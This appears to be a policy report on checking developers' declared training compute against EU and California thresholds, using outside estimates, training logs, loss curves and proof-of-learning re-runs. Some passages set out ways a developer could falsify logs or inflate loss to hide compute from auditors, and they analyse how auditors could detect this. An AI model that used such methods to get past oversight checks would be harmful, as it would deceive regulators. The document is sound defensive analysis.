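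Very low precision causes a more basic disagreement. Some experimental models store each parameter in about one bit and replace most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the design-based formula could fall to as little as 0.16 for these models. A run of 10^26 operations would then count as 2.7×10^24. However, they derived 0.16 from energy savings. Under the equal-counting rule, an addition still counts as an operation even if it uses little energy, so the total would fall much less.

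### An example near the California threshold

Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens. During reinforcement learning, the model generates 60 trillion tokens of attempts, a reward model with 50 billion parameters scores them all, and the developer trains on the best 15 trillion tokens. Earlier, the developer had abandoned a pretraining run after 10 trillion tokens and started again from scratch.

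| Work | Calculation | Operations | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × 200 billion × 50 trillion | 6.0×10^25 | 6.0×10^25 |
| Reinforcement-learning updates | 6 × 200 billion × 15 trillion | 1.8×10^25 | 7.8×10^25 |
| Generating the attempts | 2 × 200 billion × 60 trillion | 2.4×10^25 | 1.02×10^26 |
| Scoring the attempts | 2 × 50 billion × 60 trillion | 0.6×10^25 | 1.08×10^26 |
| Abandoned pretraining run | 6 × 200 billion × 10 trillion | 1.2×10^25 | 1.20×10^26 |

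A developer that counts only the work that updates the final model's parameters gets 7.8×10^25 and has no duties under California's law, SB 53. If it also counts the attempts the model makes during reinforcement learning, the total is 1.02×10^26 and the developer does have duties. SB 53 includes compute used for reinforcement learning but doesn't say which parts of it. Counting the attempts is the more natural reading, because the model has to make them in order to learn from them. Whether to count the abandoned run is much more debatable, but the model is over the threshold even without it.

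Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of items that together make up less than 20% of total compute. This would save a lot of work for a model far from a threshold, but for a model near one, it could change whether the declared figure exceeds the threshold. For example, a developer that declared 9×10^25 operations after leaving out 19% of its compute would have used 1.11×10^26, which is above a threshold of 10^26.

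If all this work ran on the same chips, a hardware-based estimate would come to around 1.2×10^26, about 50% more than the developer's figure of 7.8×10^25. An auditor would need a list of the jobs that account for the difference before deciding whether the developer had hidden anything.

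## Public disclosures and outsiders' estimates

Few developers of the largest models now publish the numbers needed to calculate their training compute.

### How often developers publish their compute

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Nine questions concern compute, including the number of operations in the final training run, the chips used, the length of the run and its energy use. Seven companies submitted reports on their own flagship models. For the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers compiled reports from public documents. Two researchers scored every answer separately, and the companies could then dispute the results.

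On average, the companies earned 26% of the points for compute. Nine of them named their compute supplier, the easiest point to earn. Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed how much compute the final training run used. Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Midjourney scored zero on compute.

IBM and Writer also spend little on training compared with the largest developers. IBM said its final pretraining run cost $2 million, and Writer said it spent about $6 million on compute. Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold, at roughly $7 million. At that price, both models would fall below the threshold, though Writer's would be close to it. Wan and colleagues found that developers were most secretive about the models thought to have used the most compute.

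The average score across all 100 questions rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. It fell partly because the researchers made the test harder, replacing more than half the questions, and scored a different set of companies. Individual cases are better evidence that disclosure got worse. AI21 Labs reported 6×10^23 FLOP for its 2024 model and gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming its compute provider. Meta had previously said how many chips it used, but for Llama 4 it gave only a combined total of 7.38 million H100 hours for pretraining.

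At 20% to 60% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, those hours correspond to between 5×10^24 and 1.6×10^25 FLOP. This range includes the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but it is a combined total for more than one model.

Google told the researchers that a compute figure, combined with a parameter count and other published details, could help competitors and attackers work out its methods. This concern has some merit, because dividing the compute by six times the number of active parameters gives the approximate number of training tokens. But it is a much stronger argument against publishing the figure than against giving it to a regulator in confidence.

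### How Epoch AI estimates undisclosed compute

Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, maintains a public database of more than 3,000 AI models. Its guide to estimating training compute, *Estimation*, starts with the developer's own figure if there is one. Otherwise, Epoch prefers the design-based method to the hardware-based one. Epoch records fine-tuning compute separately from the main total, so its figures can be lower than the count required by EU or California law.

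When a developer reveals only its spending, Epoch AI can divide that figure by the price of a chip-hour and apply the hardware formula. Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch estimated that the model used 3.4×10^25 FLOP, with a range of 1.1×10^25 to 10^26 that spans almost the entire gap between the EU and California thresholds.

Epoch AI assumed 15% to 35% utilisation in a study of Chinese developers. Suppose a company says it spent $20 million on H800 chips that rent for $2 an hour. That buys 10 million chip-hours, or between 5×10^24 and 1.2×10^25 FLOP at that utilisation. A different rental price would shift the range.

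For models with no useful training details, Epoch estimates training compute from scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do. For each benchmark, it uses models whose compute is known to fit an S-shaped curve showing how scores rise with compute. It then finds the compute at which each curve reaches the score of the model in question, and takes the median across the benchmarks.

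To test this method, Epoch withheld the known compute of several models and estimated it from their scores. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5. The method gave 1.5×10^25 FLOP for Qwen2.5 72B, which had used 7.9×10^24, and 2×10^25 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which had used 6.3×10^24. A regulator relying on these estimates would have wrongly suspected both developers of crossing the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

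Benchmark estimates also tend to be too high for newer models, because developers keep finding ways to get the same score from less compute. Epoch reduces the problem by fitting its curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. Anthropic said in December 2026 that outsiders overestimate its compute, and this bias could be one reason.

Epoch does not estimate training compute from benchmark scores for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. These models do extra computing while answering a question, which raises their scores without adding to their training compute. Most leading models now reason this way, so benchmark scores are less helpful for the models a regulator would most want to check.

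Epoch labels each record in its database by how uncertain the record is. The table shows what each of the three labels means for a model with an estimated compute of 2×10^25 FLOP.

| Label | Margin in either direction (90% confidence) | Range around 2×10^25 | Lowest estimate whose whole range is at or above 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | 6.7×10^24 to 6×10^25 | 3×10^25 |
| Likely | 10 times | 2×10^24 to 2×10^26 | 10^26 |
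| Speculative | about 30 times | 6×10^23 to 6×10^26 | 3×10^26 |

Epoch AI uses the last label for estimates that rest on leaks, benchmark scores or vague statements, such as a developer saying that training took "months". Even in the best category, an estimate of twice the EU threshold isn't precise enough to establish that a model exceeds it.

### How many models are over the thresholds

Epoch's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP contains 33 models up to mid-2025. Epoch identified another 22 that it thought were below the threshold but could not rule out. Of the 33 estimates, nine are high-precision, 14 are low-precision and ten are what Epoch calls speculative. Epoch gives no number for eight of the speculative entries. It included OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for example, because the model outperformed GPT-4.5 and OpenAI had more hardware by then. That is weak evidence of a larger run,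 since better methods could also explain the improvement.

Epoch's judgement sometimes determines whether a model is counted as above the threshold. Inflection said that its Inflection-2.5 model used 40% as much compute as GPT-4. Epoch estimates GPT-4 at 2.1×10^25 FLOP, which would put Inflection-2.5 at 8.4×10^24, below the threshold. But Inflection had said that the older Inflection-2 used 10^25 FLOP, and the new model performed better. Epoch therefore assumed that Inflection-2.5 used at least as much as Inflection-2 and put it on the list.

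Fewer models have passed 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first. Epoch's later list puts Grok 3 at 4.6×10^26 and Claude Opus 4 at 1.5×10^26, but Opus 4's probable range is 5×10^25 to 2×10^26, so it could be on either side of California's threshold. In September 2026, Epoch AI named Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5×10^26.

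The 2025 report projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 by the start of 2027, with alternative scenarios of 10 and 80. The projection extrapolates trends in spending, hardware and the number of models, so California can't use it to determine how many filings to expect. It excludes models that developers keep secret and counts a base model and its post-trained versions as one. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 releases used no more than 10^26 suggests that the projection of 30 may have been too high.

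### An estimate that a later disclosure tested

Developers rarely publish a figure after outsiders have estimated it, so few estimates can be checked. Anthropic's statement allows a partial test of one. Vladimir Nesov had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 series initially took 3×10^26 operations, assuming 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter. After the statement, Nesov changed the assumptions to about 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 7×10^25 operations.

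Both corrections were moderate, but together they cut the estimated total by a factor of four, from three times California's threshold to below it. Anthropic did not name the models that stayed under 10^26, and Nesov noted that its largest ones may have used more. The disclosure therefore shows only that the first guess was probably too high. For any Opus model that stayed under 10^26, it was too high by at least a factor of three.

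### DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million chip-hours

The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually detailed account of how it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024. The software developer Simon Willison listed the main numbers as 14.8 trillion training tokens, 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips and a cost of $5.576 million. The cost is the number of hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour, so it adds no evidence about the size of the run.

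DeepSeek's V3 technical report lists 2.664 million GPU hours of pretraining, 119,000 of training on longer passages and 5,000 of post-training. The total leaves out earlier research and experiments, as well as the training of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning models, even though V3 learned from their outputs during post-training.

The small dollar figure caused most of the argument. Outside estimates of V3's cost range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. US officials also suspected DeepSeek of holding H100 chips without authorisation.

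DeepSeek agrees with its critics that $5.6 million was not the full cost of developing V3. IBM's accounts show that its final pretraining run took $2 million of a $10 million total, with the rest going to data, experiments and post-training. If DeepSeek's spending followed the same pattern, V3 would have cost about $28 million. Estimates in the hundreds of millions depend on how many chips DeepSeek owned and what else it did with them, so they can't be checked using the hours for one run.

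For a compute threshold, the important question is whether the run was larger than DeepSeek said. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so the calculation from its design is:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) = 3.3 × 10^24 operations

At full 16-bit speed, H800 chips would perform 9.9×10^24 operations in 2.788 million chip-hours. The total estimated from the model's design is 33% of that, an ordinary utilisation rate. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format with twice the peak speed, and the total is 17% of what the chips could do at that speed. Using the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek described, 2.788 million chip-hours would take 57 days.

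As Willison noted, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 11 times as many chip-hours to train as V3. It also took about 11 times as many operations, so DeepSeek's chips did roughly the same amount of work per hour as Meta's. V3 needed less compute mostly because it was designed to use only some of its 685 billion parameters for each token, while Llama uses all 405 billion. This explains V3's low total without assuming a hidden cluster. A reader who used all 685 billion parameters in the formula would get 6×10^25 operations and might conclude that DeepSeek had concealed most of its compute.

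The suspected use of H100s makes little difference to the total either. The H800 is a version of the H100 made for China, with slower connections between chips but the same peak speed for this arithmetic. Using H100s might have broken export rules, but an H100 performs about as many operations per hour as an H800 at the same utilisation. Nvidia confirmed that it delivered the H800s used for R1 before US restrictions took effect, but that doesn't show whether DeepSeek also had H100s.

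Most of what DeepSeek left out was research and experiments, which would not count towards the EU threshold. Generating R1's outputs would count if DeepSeek kept them private. If that took a quarter as much compute as pretraining, as it did for Microsoft's phi-4, V3's total would be 4.1×10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold of 10^25. To reach the threshold, DeepSeek would have needed to omit twice as much countable compute as it declared.

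These checks make the declaration plausible but don't prove it, because the developer supplied both the token count and the GPU hours, as Meta did for Llama. To hide a run of 10^25 FLOP, DeepSeek would have had to report only a third of the true figure for each.

In September 2025, DeepSeek published its first estimate of R1's training cost, $294,000 using 512 H800 chips, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek's Hit AI Model Cost Much Less to Train than Reported* (2025). heise online's *Deepseek-R1* reported that this was well below earlier estimates. The figure covers only the additional training DeepSeek did to build R1 on top of V3. Including V3's training cost removes much of the gap with American models.

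The R1 figure can also be used to roughly check one of Epoch's estimates. At $2 per chip-hour, $294,000 pays for 147,000 chip-hours, or about 5% of V3's total. Epoch estimated that reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an experimental version whose cost is included in the R1 figure, took about a fifth as much compute as V3's pretraining. If the chips did as much computation per hour in both stages, Epoch's estimate was about four times too high. This check assumes that DeepSeek's figure is right, and no outsider has audited it.

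### What a regulator can do with an outside estimate

An outside estimate is most useful when it is far above a threshold and the developer has declared nothing. A new model with the same estimate as Grok 3, 4.6×10^26 FLOP, would be over the EU threshold even if the estimate were ten times too high. If its developer had not sent a notification, the Commission could reasonably ask why. Officials could also routinely compare Epoch's list with the notifications they receive. For now, missing notifications for the 33 models mean little, because providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

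Outside estimates can't show whether a model close to the threshold has crossed it. Suppose a developer in California says its model took 9×10^25 operations, and Epoch confidently estimates 1.8×10^26. The estimate is twice the developer's figure, but its 90% range runs from 6×10^25 to 5.4×10^26, so the developer may be telling the truth.

If a company never releases or announces a model, outsiders also have almost nothing from which to estimate its training compute. They have no benchmark scores, technical report or stated cost.

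## Training logs and loss curves as a check on a declaration

A training log is the most direct evidence of how much compute a run used. An official who has the log can add up the tokens instead of estimating them from a rental price or a benchmark score. Deciding whether to believe the log is harder, because the company that made the declaration also wrote the log.

### What the log of a large run contains

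Few developers publish the logs of large training runs. Meta released one in 2022 for OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters. In it, the engineers on duty noted crashes, faulty machines and changes to the settings. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes records of its OLMo models. These are mostly numbers that the training software recorded automatically, and the institute also releases the training data, the code and hundreds of checkpoints. An auditor would want both kinds of record, using the numbers to see that a run stopped and the engineers' notes to learn why.

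| Field | What it records | What an auditor can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Step | How many times the software has updated the parameters | The step count stored in each checkpoint |
| Batch size | Tokens processed per step | The settings file |
| Total tokens | All tokens processed so far | The declared tokens, and records from the system that supplied the data |
| Loss | The model's average error on the latest batch | The loss of a saved checkpoint on the same text |
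| Learning rate | How large an adjustment the software makes at each step | The schedule planned before the run |
| Gradient norm | How strongly the latest batch pushes the parameters to change | Sudden jumps in the loss |
| Time per step | How long each update took | The declared utilisation and chip-hours |
| Chips in use | How many chips worked on the run | The data centre's job records, or a cloud bill |
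| Restarts | When the run stopped, and which checkpoint it resumed from | The dates of the checkpoint files |

The learning rate can help an auditor check whether a training log is complete. Developers commonly raise it briefly at the start of a run and then lower it over a planned number of steps. If the log ends while the learning rate is still partway down, either the developer stopped the run early or someone removed the end of the log.

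The first few loss readings can also show whether a run started from an already trained model. A model with random parameters predicts about as well as guessing uniformly among all the tokens in its vocabulary, so with 50,000 tokens its loss starts near 10.8 (the natural logarithm of 50,000). If the logged loss starts at 2.5, the model had already learned a great deal. Under the EU guidelines, the developer would have to add the compute used to train that earlier model.

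### Comparing the log with the declaration

Meta published enough about OPT-175B to show how the checks work, although the model is far below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and California's of 10^26. Meta trained it on 300 billion tokens, at about 2 million tokens per step, so the log should run to roughly 150,000 steps. The design-based formula gives 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens, or 3.15×10^23 operations.

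Meta used 992 A100 chips and reported speeds of up to 147 trillion operations per second on each. At that speed, training would take 25 days, or 33 if Meta's figure also counts forward passes that the software repeated to save memory. The run took about two months. Multiplying the number of chips by that reported speed and the full two months would give about 7.6×10^23 operations, more than twice the total calculated from the model's design.

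The restarts explain much of the difference. Hardware failures forced the engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times, and they estimated that it restarted automatically another 70 times or more. They also swapped out over 100 machines. At other times the loss rose sharply, and they resumed from an earlier checkpoint with a lower learning rate.

Each restart repeats some work. If a run crashes at step 10,900 and the last checkpoint is from step 10,000, the software has to redo 900 steps, and a complete log contains both versions. The chips did that work twice, but the Frontier Model Forum's method would count it only once. If each of OPT's 105 or so restarts had repeated 250 steps, the chips would have done about 26,000 extra steps, 17% more than the final model needed. An auditor who finds step numbers going backwards should therefore expect a matching checkpoint. A log that runs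 for months without interruption would be suspicious, given that Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1.

A hypothetical training run near California's threshold shows where these checks succeed and fail. Suppose a developer trains a model with 250 billion active parameters for 3.8 million steps of 20 million tokens each. The run processes 76 trillion tokens and takes 1.14×10^26 operations. The developer deletes the last 800,000 steps from the log and declares 60 trillion tokens, or 9×10^25 operations. In the shortened log, the number of steps multiplied by the batch size exactly equals the declared token count.

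At four seconds per step, 3 million steps take 139 days, but the real run took 176. An auditor with the data centre's job records would see 37 unexplained days on the same chips. The developer could hide them by changing the recorded time per step to 5.1 seconds. On 19,000 H100 chips, that would lower the apparent utilisation from 40% to just under 32%, well within the usual range for language models. To expose the change, the auditor would have to time some steps on the same chips or repeat part of the run.

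The developer would also have to alter the step count in the final checkpoint and rewrite the learning rates so that they reach their minimum at step 3 million. The auditor can load any surviving checkpoint, run it on the text from the corresponding step and compare the result with the logged loss. This works only if the developer kept the checkpoints. They take up a lot of storage, so a developer may have an innocent reason for deleting most of them.

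A log written by the audited company can prove that its declaration matches its records, but not that the records are complete. Each additional record makes a false declaration harder to produce, because the developer has to falsify all the records so that they agree. But the records may not show a second run in another data centre, or synthetic data that the developer generated in separate jobs.

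### Predicting loss from parameters and tokens

An auditor might try to check the log against the model itself. More training data generally lowers the loss, so a model whose loss is too low for its declared number of tokens may have been trained on more. To make this comparison, the auditor needs a formula that predicts loss from the amount of training.

The best-known formula comes from a 2022 DeepMind study by Hoffmann and colleagues, usually called Chinchilla after the model they built with it. They trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and fitted this equation to the results:

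L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the final loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from limited parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

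Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, so the predicted loss is:

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

With half the tokens, the last term rises to 0.198 and the predicted loss to 1.97. Training compute falls by half, from 5.9×10^23 to 2.9×10^23 operations, but the loss rises by only about 0.035, less than 2%.

The constants are uncertain by about that much. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to reproduce the 2022 fit using 240 of its results, which they recovered from the colours of the points in a published chart, with each loss accurate to within about 0.01. They found that the published constants fitted these results badly, for two reasons. The original value of b, 0.2849, had been rounded to 0.28, which inflated the data term by about 13% for a typical run. The fitting software had also stopped before it found the best answer,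 as Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed.

*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) gives a third set of constants, from a software test that used only the 217 runs below 10^21 operations. The table shows what all three sets predict for a model of Chinchilla's size.

| Constants | Loss with 1.4 trillion tokens | Loss with 0.7 trillion tokens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 1.937 | 1.972 | 0.035 |
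| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 1.974 | 1.996 | 0.022 |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, 2026 | 2.023 | 2.037 | 0.014 |

An auditor who measured a loss of 1.97 would infer 0.7 trillion training tokens from the 2022 constants and 1.4 trillion from the 2024 constants. All three fits are based on the same experiments, so the disagreement comes from how people selected the results and fitted the curve.

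An auditor who wanted to reproduce a developer's fitted curve would need to know the fitting procedure as well as the data. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the original procedure, in which the software starts from each point on a grid of possible constants and keeps the best result. For the five constants here, the grid has 4,500 starting points.

Loss becomes an even weaker check as runs get larger, because the data term is small in large runs. For a model with the parameters and tokens of Llama 3.1 405B, halving the tokens raises the predicted loss by 0.018 with the 2022 constants and by 0.009 with the 2024 ones. Cutting them by 30% raises it by 0.009 and 0.004, respectively. These figures extend the formula far beyond the models used to fit it. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) reports that the formula isn't flexible enough for very long training runs, and that scaling laws may overestimate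 how much extra data lowers the loss, in which case the real differences would be even smaller.

### Why the regulator needs the developer's own curve

None of these constants would apply to a new commercial model, because they describe DeepMind's text and tokenization and models built to a 2022 design. A developer with better data or a better design can reach the same performance with much less compute.

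Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how large this effect is by combining the public training recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. In runs of up to 10^19 FLOP, they found that better data had made training 12 times more compute-efficient, while better models had made it 3.7 times more compute-efficient. They compared the models by benchmark scores because loss on a fixed text doesn't fairly compare models trained on different data.

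A loss curve fitted to a developer's own models can be much more accurate than one fitted to other developers' models. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had correctly predicted GPT-4's final loss from far smaller models trained in the same way. If a regulator had small runs that used the declared model's data and design, it could fit a curve to them and compare the model's final loss with the loss predicted for the declared compute.

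The developer would also supply the small runs, but an examiner could afford to repeat a few, since a run of 10^21 operations costs about $700 at the price Heim and Koessler used. The examiner would need the developer's training data, which companies guard closely. Even with that data, the examiner would have to detect differences of about 0.01 in the loss of a very large model. An examiner using this method might discover that a developer had declared only a tenth of its tokens, but could not determine whether a model was slightly above or below a threshold.

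A pretraining loss curve does not show reinforcement learning, so a developer could add 2×10^25 operations of it without changing the curve. An auditor therefore also needs the logs from the reinforcement learning stage, including records of the attempts the model generated.

### The loss trends published by OpenAI and Anthropic

Before November 22, 2026, outsiders couldn't try this even roughly with the leading companies' models, because the companies kept their losses secret. On that date, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a chart of the company's pretraining losses.

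The chart shows the loss, also called log-perplexity, of 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5. According to Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, OpenAI measured them all on the same text from its own codebase, which it had kept out of the training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best public model, has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November has a loss of 0.732, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These losses are far below Chinchilla's floor of 1.69 because OpenAI tested the models on computer code, which is usually much easier to predict than ordinary writing.

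Cotra and Denain, who work at the evaluation group METR, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 with a chart of Anthropic's losses. 机器之心 reports a loss of 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 and 0.279 for three successive versions of Claude Sonnet in 2024 and early 2025. Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model, has a loss of 0.237. Three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026 have losses of 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225.

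Loss is an average per token, and Anthropic and OpenAI split text into tokens differently, so the fact that Anthropic's figures are about a third of OpenAI's doesn't mean that its models predict text three times as well. Suppose two models both give the right word a probability of one in eight. If the first model treats the word as one token, its loss is 2.08 per token. If the second splits the word into three tokens and gives each a probability of one half, its loss is 0.69 per token for the same prediction.

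*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), published the same day as OpenAI's chart, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, so a simple comparison would make its models look much closer to any fixed limit. Token counts alone probably don't account for a threefold difference, and the companies may also have used different kinds of text or units. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove the effect of token counts. The companies would still need to test their models on the same text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could arrange this fairly easily.

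Even comparisons within one company need care. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for GPT-4 and GPT-4o splitting text differently. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubted that such problems explained the shape of the chart, but the philosopher Toby Ord worried that they might.

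Neither chart can confirm a compute figure. The losses of Anthropic's models fell steeply in 2026, but Anthropic trained most of the models it released that year with no more than 10^26 operations. Someone who assumed that compute had risen as sharply as loss fell would have wrongly suspected that these models crossed California's threshold. OpenAI's chart could lead to the opposite mistake, because GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses almost three years apart, and that flat stretch doesn't show how much compute OpenAI used to train the models in between.

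### What Pachocki and Kaplan think loss is good for

Pachocki and Kaplan were discussing how to limit the pace of AI development, but some of their arguments also apply to checking declarations. Pachocki wants developers to use loss to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. He proposes limits, based on loss and other measurements, that companies would promise not to cross until they can better understand and monitor their models. According to Larsen and colleagues' summary, he acknowledges four difficulties: comparing companies, connecting loss with practical tests, accounting for progress outside pretraining, and not knowing how low loss can go.

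Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to using it as the main basis for a limit. One reason is that companies could respond by relying more on reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Another is that a developer can easily make its loss look worse than it should be. This second reason matters directly for compute declarations.

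A developer hiding compute would want its loss to look worse, since a higher loss suggests less training. 机器之心, reporting on Kaplan's article, says a developer could do this by changing how it lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining, adding other training goals, or letting the test text differ in format from the training text. The finished model could be just as good after reinforcement learning, and customers don't buy a model for its pretraining loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing. In the Chinchilla example, raising the loss by 0.035 would make a run look half its true size.

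Larsen and colleagues give a cruder example. A capable model that never outputs the letter Z would have an infinite loss on any text containing a Z. They expect auditors to catch tricks like this by reading the training code and examining the data, and perhaps by training the model a little further to bring out abilities the developer has suppressed. They also warn that what counts as cheating may be unclear. A company might have good reasons to train its model to predict several tokens at once, even though that changes what its loss means.

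A low loss is harder to fake than a high one, provided the examiner chooses the test text and the developer hasn't trained on it. Measured loss would therefore be better evidence against a developer that exaggerated its compute than against one that understated it, but regulators enforcing a reporting threshold mostly have to worry about understatement.

### Who can inspect the logs now

The outsiders closest to these records are evaluators working inside the companies. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's, including company equipment, a workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

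Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information among the details the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish. The company says it is instead giving evaluators deep access to its information and having them share their evidence and conclusions about risk. METR's team may therefore be able to see training logs, but its job is to assess risk, which doesn't necessarily involve recalculating total training compute.

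*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a somewhat wider role that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described in September. Embedded evaluators would verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. To examine a training pipeline, evaluators would almost certainly have to look at some of its logs. Amodei did not mention the further task of checking those logs against the declared compute.

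OpenAI announced similar arrangements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has agreed a scope of work with OpenAI that determines whether it can check training compute. All four publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

An evaluator who checked a declared compute total might not be able to publish the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. A similar report on compute could confirm that a model was below 10^26 operations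 without giving the total.

Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check because it has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can withdraw its authority at any time. The social ties matter less for adding up a log than for judging how dangerous a model is, since a second evaluator could repeat the sum and get the same answer. The lack of authority is a more serious problem here, because an evaluator who can't insist on seeing every job that ran on the company's chips has to rely on the company to disclose which logs exist. In the Hugging Face case, for example, OpenAI limited outside investigators to 18 days of activity.

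These evaluators also work under agreements with the companies, not for a regulator. If METR found an undeclared run in Anthropic's logs, its agreement with Anthropic would determine how much it could publish. Even a published note that Anthropic had redacted a finding about training compute could give the European Commission a reason to request the logs.

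## Re-running parts of a training run

An auditor who doubts a training log can repeat some of the training. If the log is accurate, training from one checkpoint with the recorded data and settings should produce a model very close to the next checkpoint.

### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, designed a method of this kind to settle disputes over who had trained a model. During training, the developer keeps a record, often called a transcript, that contains:

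- checkpoints saved at regular intervals
- a list of the data used in each step, in order
- a hash of that data, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data
- the settings, such as the architecture and learning rate.

The verifier first checks that the starting parameters are random or come from an earlier model with its own transcript. Without this check, the developer could leave the earlier training out of its total. Jia and colleagues applied a statistical test for randomness to two small image classifiers. One failed after an average of seven training steps and the other after a single step, so even a little undeclared earlier training would show.

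The verifier then picks an interval between two checkpoints, loads the first checkpoint, repeats the recorded steps and measures how far the resulting parameters are from those in the second. The interval passes if the distance is within a set tolerance. Because the hashes already commit the developer to specific data, the developer can wait to reveal that data until the verifier has chosen which intervals to repeat.

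A transcript that passes gives an official the inputs to the design-based formula: the number of parameters, the tokens per step and the number of steps. Repeating an interval on the same type of chip also shows whether the recorded time per step is right.

Jia and colleagues were mainly worried about a thief who has the finished model and wants to fake its history using little compute. A developer that understates its compute is harder to catch, because it has the real history and might use more compute to create a false one than it used for training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) tried to address this stronger opponent in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, but they describe their tests as heuristics and don't prove that the tests can't be fooled. Some early schemes were weaker than their designers had claimed.

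### Why honest repeats differ

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which a chip adds them can change the answer. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives the example of adding 10.02, 0.2 and a number close to 13.16. Two orders give sums that differ in the last binary digit after rounding to 16 bits. A chip splits each large sum among thousands of small processors, and different types of chip split it differently, so the same training step can produce slightly different parameters on each type. The next step starts from those parameters, and the gap grows.

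Jia and colleagues measured this drift as a share of the distance between two models trained independently. For the smaller classifier, the drift was about 0.1% when they repeated the training one step at a time, and between 77% and 97%, depending on how they measured distance, when they repeated the whole run from the start. An honest developer would fail a test that compared only the final models, so the verifier has to check short intervals instead.

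Training software has settings meant to make results repeatable. In the same experiments, these settings roughly halved the drift for the smaller classifier but did not reduce it for the larger one. They also slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. Srivastava and colleagues later got identical results from repeated runs on a single type of chip, but not across different types.

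The method removes the remaining differences between the developer's results and the auditor's. Both calculate with more digits than the model needs and round after each layer, which nearly always gives them the same number. If a result falls so close to a rounding boundary that another chip might round it the other way, the developer records which way it rounded, and the auditor copies that choice.

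With this method, Srivastava and colleagues exactly reproduced the full training of an image classifier with 23 million parameters and the fine-tuning of GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, on three types of Nvidia chip. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 roundings per step. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor.

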